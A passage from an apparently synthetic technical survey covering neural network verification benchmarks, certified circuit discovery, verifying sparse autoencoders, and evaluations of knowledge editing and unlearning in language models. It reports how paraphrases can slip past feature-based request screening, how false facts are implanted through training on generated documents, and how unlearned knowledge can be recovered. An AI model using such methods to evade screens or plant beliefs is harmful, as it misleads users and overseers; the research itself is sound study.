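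| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by other entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision warnings) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 59–100% |
| safeNLP (text classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 32–99% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logical formulas) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% | 10–100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% | 76–100% |
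| NN4Sys (database and video systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% | 9–62% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% | 51–100% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% | 13–84% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 5–95% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for image generators with only five inputs and up to 68 million parameters, but not every problem for the far smaller CORA classifiers. Networks with many inputs are not always hard to verify either. The MetaRoom networks have the most inputs in the table, but their problems involve tiny camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Few units are likely to switch on or off over such a small range, though the competition report doesn't include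 a count.

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses networks much like those in the hardness proofs. Each encodes a random formula with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Three tools solved all 100 problems, half of which had satisfiable formulas. Another tool, PyRAT, found satisfying inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable. This fits the difference between NP and co-NP. The perfect scores are consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the hardest formulas. Ordinary satisfiability solvers also solve random formulas of this size easily.

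Solved problems show that verification is sometimes feasible, including on some trained networks of useful size, but we can infer little from them about the problems that remain. α,β-CROWN left 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems unsolved, and these might need two more minutes or an impractically long time. A timeout doesn't prove that a problem is hard. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit.

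The percentages also aren't estimates of how often verification succeeds on trained networks in general. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify, which makes it harder. The time limits, on the other hand, discourage people from proposing problems that take days.

NNV's 95% in the last row is suspect. The tool reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and found no counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same problems, so their results conflict on at least 19. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

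Rounding made such conflicts harder to settle, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers recorded no errors for NNV when they required an exact violation on their own hardware, but 19 across the main track when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

### The distance to language models

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. The largest open language models now have around a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 260,000 times as many as the larger CIFAR-100 classifier.

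Transformers are also harder to bound than networks made only of ReLU layers, because attention multiplies activations together. The competition's two vision transformers for classifying images had two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small because they were difficult to verify, and replaced the usual normalisation layers with a different kind.

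In the text benchmark, safeNLP, the proof covers only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, uses that list to decide, for example, whether the sentence asks a chatbot if it is human. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated paraphrases of a sentence. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

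### Circuits with guarantees

Verifiers can also check claims about which parts of a network its answers depend on. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits that match the full network across a continuous region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. Components outside the circuit are held at fixed values, usually 0, and the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's output at every point in the region. Compact proofs, by contrast, bound average accuracy.

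To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues combine it with the full network into one larger network. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing each component in turn, leaving it out only if the verifier proves that the circuit's outputs still match the network's. For comparison, they run the same search with a test that uses less compute and checks the match only on sampled inputs.

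The experiments used small image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and a network for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. The table gives averages over 100 circuits for each dataset.

| Dataset | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region |
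|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits match the network throughout the region, and on average they are only one to three components larger than the sampled circuits. Both methods remove components in the same way and differ only in the inputs they cover, so the sampled circuits failed because the test was too narrow. However, the evidence comes from small image networks, and a circuit counts as a failure even if it exceeds the tolerance at only one unusual point.

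Certification took between about 2,000 and 18,000 times as long as sampling. The search calls the verifier only once per component, so the potentially exponential running time comes from the calls themselves.

Hadad and colleagues also tested whether a circuit still gives nearly the right output when the rest of the network, instead of being fixed at 0, can take any activations it has on some input in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or average values passed. The certified circuits all passed, but finding one took from 3 minutes on TaxiNet to 90 minutes on CIFAR-10.

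Removing components one at a time can leave parts that a circuit doesn't need, such as two neurons that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the test is *monotonic*, meaning adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. A single round of removals then leaves a circuit that contains no smaller passing circuit.

Monotonicity provably holds for circuits that must pass both kinds of test, provided that the region for the second contains the region for the first and that activations can be mixed freely. Free mixing means that if some components take certain values on one input and the rest take certain values on another, some single input produces all these values together. This condition is demanding. It fails, for example, when two neurons copy the same input, because one can't be 0.2 while the other is 0.8. The theorem on minimality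 may therefore apply to few ordinary networks, but the certificates that a circuit matches the network don't rely on it.

For monotonic tests, one can also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible by finding *blocking sets*. A blocking set is a group of components from which every passing circuit contains at least one. In the earlier ten-neuron network with the pairs AB, AC, BC and CD, the input neuron, the output neuron, A, B and C each form a blocking set on their own when the input is 1. Any two of the four pair neurons also form one, because removing both leaves only two pairs. A sufficient circuit must therefore contain those first five neurons and three or more pair neurons, which makes at least eight, so the eight-neuron circuit is the smallest.

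In the experiments, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three components. The resulting lower bounds sometimes equalled the size of the circuit that the removal search found, which proves that circuit is as small as possible. The binary search for quasi-minimal circuits was faster but left larger circuits.

### Circuits that survive a change of dataset

Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, and swapping a few of them can change the circuit that a discovery method returns. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, limit this sensitivity. Their procedure runs any existing discovery method many times, deleting a random selection of examples before each run, and counts how often each component appears in the circuit. It includes components that nearly always appear, excludes those that almost never appear, and abstains on the rest.

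Suppose each run deletes each example independently with probability 90%, and one neuron appears in the circuit in more than 95% of runs. If someone replaces five examples, a run deletes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the replacement doesn't affect that run. Even if the neuron vanished from the circuit in the other 41% of runs, it would still appear in at least 95 − 41 = 54% of all runs. With six replacements, the figure could fall to 48%, which is less than half, so the guarantee covers up to five.

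In general, for deletion probability p and threshold τ, the guarantee covers the largest number of changes r for which

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Additions and deletions also count as changes. The researcher estimates the frequencies from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The calculation guarantees that the neuron keeps its majority, but not that it keeps its 95%, so repeating the whole procedure on the changed dataset could still lead to an abstention.

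Deleting more examples strengthens the guarantee but leaves each run with less data. With p = 0.9, each run uses about a tenth of the examples, and the guarantee covers at most six changes, whatever the threshold.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. On images unlike those used for discovery, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. The certified circuit for recognising African crocodiles, for instance, left out a neuron that responds to birds, which the ordinary circuit had included. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy.

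This method works on larger networks because it needs no verifier, only repeated runs of an ordinary circuit-discovery algorithm. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only whether the algorithm's output is stable, not whether the circuit is correct. For example, an algorithm that returned the same circuit for every dataset would pass, even though it would be useless.

### Testing sparse autoencoders with a verifier

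Researchers often decode a language model's features using a sparse autoencoder or a *transcoder*, a similar network that uses a few active features to imitate one of the model's perceptron blocks. The features are informative only if this replacement behaves like the part of the model it replaces. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such replacements for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

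The first test measured how much paraphrasing a sentence changes the 20 most active features. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before a target word, and a major one is a rewrite of the sentence by a language model. The score is the number of features in both lists of 20, before and after paraphrasing, divided by the number in at least one list.

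After minor paraphrases, the average score across layers ranged from 0.37 for the GPT-2 autoencoder to 0.79 for the GPT-2 transcoder. After major ones, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, which means that about 5 to 14 of the 20 features stayed the same. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by these features would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the paraphrase.

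A high score alone would not make a replacement trustworthy. If large biases kept the same features active on every input, the score would be a perfect 1 whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement and the model.

The input region for each word is continuous and contains every blend of its synonyms' activations. The verifier tries to prove that, across this region, the replacement's output differs from the correct output by at most δ in every coordinate. A binary search finds the smallest δ it can prove, and a search for damaging inputs finds a difference that does occur. The true worst case lies between these two values.

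The proven bound on the error was below 1 for the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1. Adversarial paraphrases changed the model's own activations by about that much, so the error is not negligible. The gap grew in later layers, and loose bounds can't be the only reason, because the differences found by direct search grew too.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2 to keep its error small across whole regions. This lowered the proven bound by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, averaging about 14 active features, 81% fewer than before.

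Even after retraining, the verifier could prove survival throughout the region for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should show different features. Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The region contains blends of synonyms that match no actual text, and a feature may survive every real paraphrase without the verifier being able to prove it.

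The guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Carrying the full set of paraphrases through the earlier layers makes the bounds too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff build each layer's region from the activations of sampled paraphrases. An unsampled paraphrase could fall outside that region. They propose linking the layers by proving that all possible outputs of one block lie within the region certified for the next. For the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2, the certified region is still about five times too small for this.

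## Experiments on edited and unlearned language models

No verifier can yet handle a whole language model, so researchers who change a fact in a language model test the result by asking the model questions. These experiments mostly measure knowledge by the model's answers, though studies of *unlearning*, which aims to remove facts instead of replacing them, sometimes also measure what a probe can decode from the activations.

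### How researchers score an edit

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties of a good edit. *Reliability* means the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. *Generality* means it also gives the new answer to similar questions, such as paraphrases. *Locality* means its other answers stay the same, and *efficiency* means the edit takes little time and memory.

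One measure of locality is drawdown, the relative loss of accuracy on a test set. If a model answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an edit and answers 780 correctly afterwards, the drawdown is 2.5%. After a series of edits, researchers also measure how many of the earlier edits still hold. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also measures the model's general capabilities, including reasoning and following instructions.

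Mazzia and colleagues define generality over all similar inputs and locality over all dissimilar ones. The scores come from samples of these inputs, so they only estimate how often an edit behaves well.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also test facts that should change as a consequence of an edit. One edit they mention moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. A consistent model should then answer as follows:

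| Question | Before | After | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Rome | The edited fact |
| Where would a tourist go to visit the Louvre? | Paris | Rome | A paraphrase |
| Which city is the Musée du Louvre in? | Paris | Rome | Another name for the subject |
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Italy | A logical consequence |
| Which river flows through the Louvre's city? | Seine | Tiber | The edit combined with a fact about Rome |
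| Which city is the Mona Lisa in? | Paris | Rome | The edit combined with a fact about a painting |
| When did the Louvre open as a museum? | 1793 | 1793 | An unrelated fact about the Louvre |
| Which city is the Musée d'Orsay in? | Paris | Paris | A fact about a similar subject |

Some questions have no settled answer after the edit, such as which museum in Paris now has the most visitors.

### Do the consequences follow?

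Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database. They generated an average of about 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. They counted only edits that succeeded and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

The tests covered ROME, the rank-one method described earlier; MEMIT, which extends it to many facts at once; and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Edited models nearly always gave the new answer when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse on questions about the edit's logical consequences. For ROME on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to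 them.

In a sample of 200 failed ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45% and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

The models did better when the prompt stated the new fact, starting with "Imagine that", than when their weights were edited. On random facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. LLaMA's original weights were therefore already enough to compute many of the consequences quickly. Finding a weight change with the same effect could still be hard.

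### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether *causal tracing* predicts where an edit will work best. Causal tracing is the noise-and-restore procedure that Meng and colleagues used to choose ROME's layers.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, it compared the causal tracing result with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. Success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, so raising it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

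ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The experiments covered only simple facts and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

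One possible explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. An editing method can therefore change an answer without finding the part of the network that normally produces it. This means that editing is not necessarily hard just because finding circuits is, and that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights originally stored the fact.

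### Realistic scoring

Many of the high scores for editing came from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from standard question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Under a realistic test, six methods succeeded on 38.5% of the questions on average for one version of Llama 2, compared with the roughly 96% typically reported in earlier work.

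Much of the gap came from giving the model information about the right answer during the test. With *teacher forcing*, the tester corrects each word the model gets wrong before asking for the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "John", the tester replaces it with "Horacio", and the model can still get credit for "Coppola". Testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors.

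Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the output cut-off alone on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. When they let the model stop by itself, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, and a fine-tuning method's fell from 100% to 20.2%. The models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. The earlier scores were high because of how researchers measured success, which is unrelated to computational complexity.

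### Thousands of successive edits

A deployed model would need a steady stream of updates. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, models edited with the fine-tuning method still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, while those edited with other methods averaged 9.3%. New edits undid earlier ones and damaged unrelated knowledge.

Other methods handle longer sequences. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports these scores after 15,000 edits to Llama 3:

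| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, almost always gives the new answer to the original question but usually fails on paraphrases, so it would look like the best method if judged on reliability alone. MEMOIR's results are much more balanced. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on the same type of questions, GRACE's reliability after a single edit was 99.9% with lenient scoring but 3.6% with realistic scoring, so MEMOIR's results might also be lower under a realistic test.

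*HiEdit* (2026) makes up to 20,000 edits to Llama 3, choosing different layers for different facts. In the paper's examples, competing methods often produce broken text or lose early edits, while HiEdit retains both early and recent ones. These examples don't measure how often the method succeeds.

Real updates are also more varied than those in most benchmarks. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 506,035 questions from changes made to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Some questions combine two updates. For example, a model that has learned that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod should be able to say who makes the product that podcasts are named after. The researchers found that editing methods transferred poorly to this scale. Looking facts up in an external store,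 or continuing ordinary training and merging the resulting models, could work better.

### How deep an edit goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Many of the tests involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

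AlphaEdit, which makes targeted weight changes, did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without making the model use the fact consistently. Slocum and colleagues had much more success with ordinary training on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that described a world in which the fact was true. These models applied the fact in new settings and usually defended it when another model argued against it. The variety of the documents mattered, since training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well.

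The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the same law as false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it.

Some targeted edits make a model contradict the sentence used to edit it. In an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), a model edited with "X is not Y" completed "X is" with Y, just as it did when edited with "X is Y". This suggests that the edit created a shortcut from X to Y without changing what the model represents about X.

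### Are unlearned facts gone?

A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the fact in its activations or weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *concealment*, where a suitable prompt still brings out the fact, from *erasure*, where no prompt does. The paper classifies two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, as erasure. After either method, a measure based on the model's internals falls to its level for facts the model never knew. The paper acknowledges that a little further training can bring some of the knowledge back.

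*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), however, finds that existing recovery techniques retrieve a substantial share of the facts these methods were meant to remove. For five methods, including RMU and NPO, questions that require several steps of reasoning usually recover more than direct questions do. This finding and the previous one can both be right, because a low reading on one internal measure does not rule out recovering a fact another way.

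Other results also point towards suppression. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some forgotten facts by intervening on a model's activations. The researchers prepared the intervention using only English data that contained none of the forgotten facts, yet the intervention also worked in other languages. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), standard unlearning mainly suppresses the usual wording of an answer and leaves the key information largely intact.

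Unlearning can also be too broad and too narrow at once. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that removing one fact from a small Llama model disturbed other facts, including some only distantly related to it, yet the removal carried over only weakly to Russian and Portuguese.

Tests do not always recover unlearned knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them problems that call for those algorithms. For 9 of the 20, none of the three models tested succeeded without hints. These results don't establish whether the knowledge remained, because a better test might have recovered it where the models failed, and where they succeeded they may have worked out the algorithm again from other things they knew.

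The same ambiguity affects recovery through further training, which may teach the fact again instead of uncovering it. A fair comparison would give the same training to a model that never learned the fact. If the unlearned model recovers the fact much faster than the other model learns it, traces of the fact probably remained after unlearning.

A fact is gone only if no recovery method of a certain kind works, which is another "for all" claim. The claim has to hold for every prompt up to a given length, or even for every small change to the weights, as in the problem of uncertain weights, so a hundred failed recovery attempts don't prove it.

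### Three explanations for failed edits

Attempts to make a consistent edit might fail because finding one is computationally hard. In the general repair problem, a weight change must work on every input, while a benchmark tests each edit with only a few dozen questions. Running the model on those questions quickly checks a proposed edit, so the benchmark task lacks the every-input requirement that makes general repair so difficult. Choosing the weights can still be NP-hard, as the example of finding weights that add up to 75 showed, but nobody has shown that editing trained language models involves such hard choices.

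A simpler explanation is that the editing method's objective doesn't include the consequences of an edit. If it only raises the probability of "Rome" after "The Louvre is in", nothing requires the model to give "Italy" as the country. Slocum and colleagues' results support this explanation, because training on varied documents succeeded on the same model where targeted edits failed. But training on documents also used far more text and computation, and AlphaEdit received the main parts of each description as separate edits, so a narrow objective may not be its only problem.

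The model might also have been inconsistent before the edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compare editing with belief revision. They question whether language models have a single set of beliefs to revise, because a model trained on many authors' texts may imitate different authors in different contexts. Even a consistent reasoner can have several equally good ways to revise its beliefs, for example after learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country.

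To measure inconsistency, the same researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters on text about an invented world with 100,000 facts, where a person's school affects their likely occupation. A statistical model using Bayes' rule supplied the correct probabilities before and after each edit. The edits nearly always changed the intended fact, but when another answer should have changed as a result, the edited language model gave the correct new one only 1% of the time.

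The model was incoherent before any edit. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. The editing method also trained only on the new sentence, so the experiment can't show whether the incoherence after editing came from this narrow objective or from the model's earlier inconsistency. A larger model might also do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge.

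### An experiment to separate the explanations

Such an invented world would allow a more direct comparison. Researchers could train two groups of models on it, one with enough examples of reasoning to make its answers consistent and one without. They would then edit some models in each group to hold only the new fact, and others to hold the new fact and half of its consequences. They would test all the models on the other half.

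If including some consequences in the editing objective made the others follow in both the consistent and inconsistent models, the narrow objective would be the main cause of the failures. If the others followed only in the consistent models, prior inconsistency would matter too. If they didn't follow even in the consistent models, computational hardness would be one possible cause, and another would be that no suitable edit exists within the allowed budget.

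To exclude that possibility, the researchers could plant a solution by choosing a small set of weights and training only those until the edited model passed every test. They would then run other editing methods, without revealing the chosen weights, to look for an equally small change that works. If the time needed by the best methods grew exponentially with the size of the model, that would be evidence that finding such a change is hard even when one exists.

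The failure of existing methods to find an edit quickly would not prove that the task is infeasible, because a better method might succeed. In MEMOIR's tests, after 7,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT scored 0.00 on average and AlphaEdit 0.01, while MEMOIR scored 0.92. Someone who had tried only MEMIT and AlphaEdit might have wrongly concluded that the task was infeasible.
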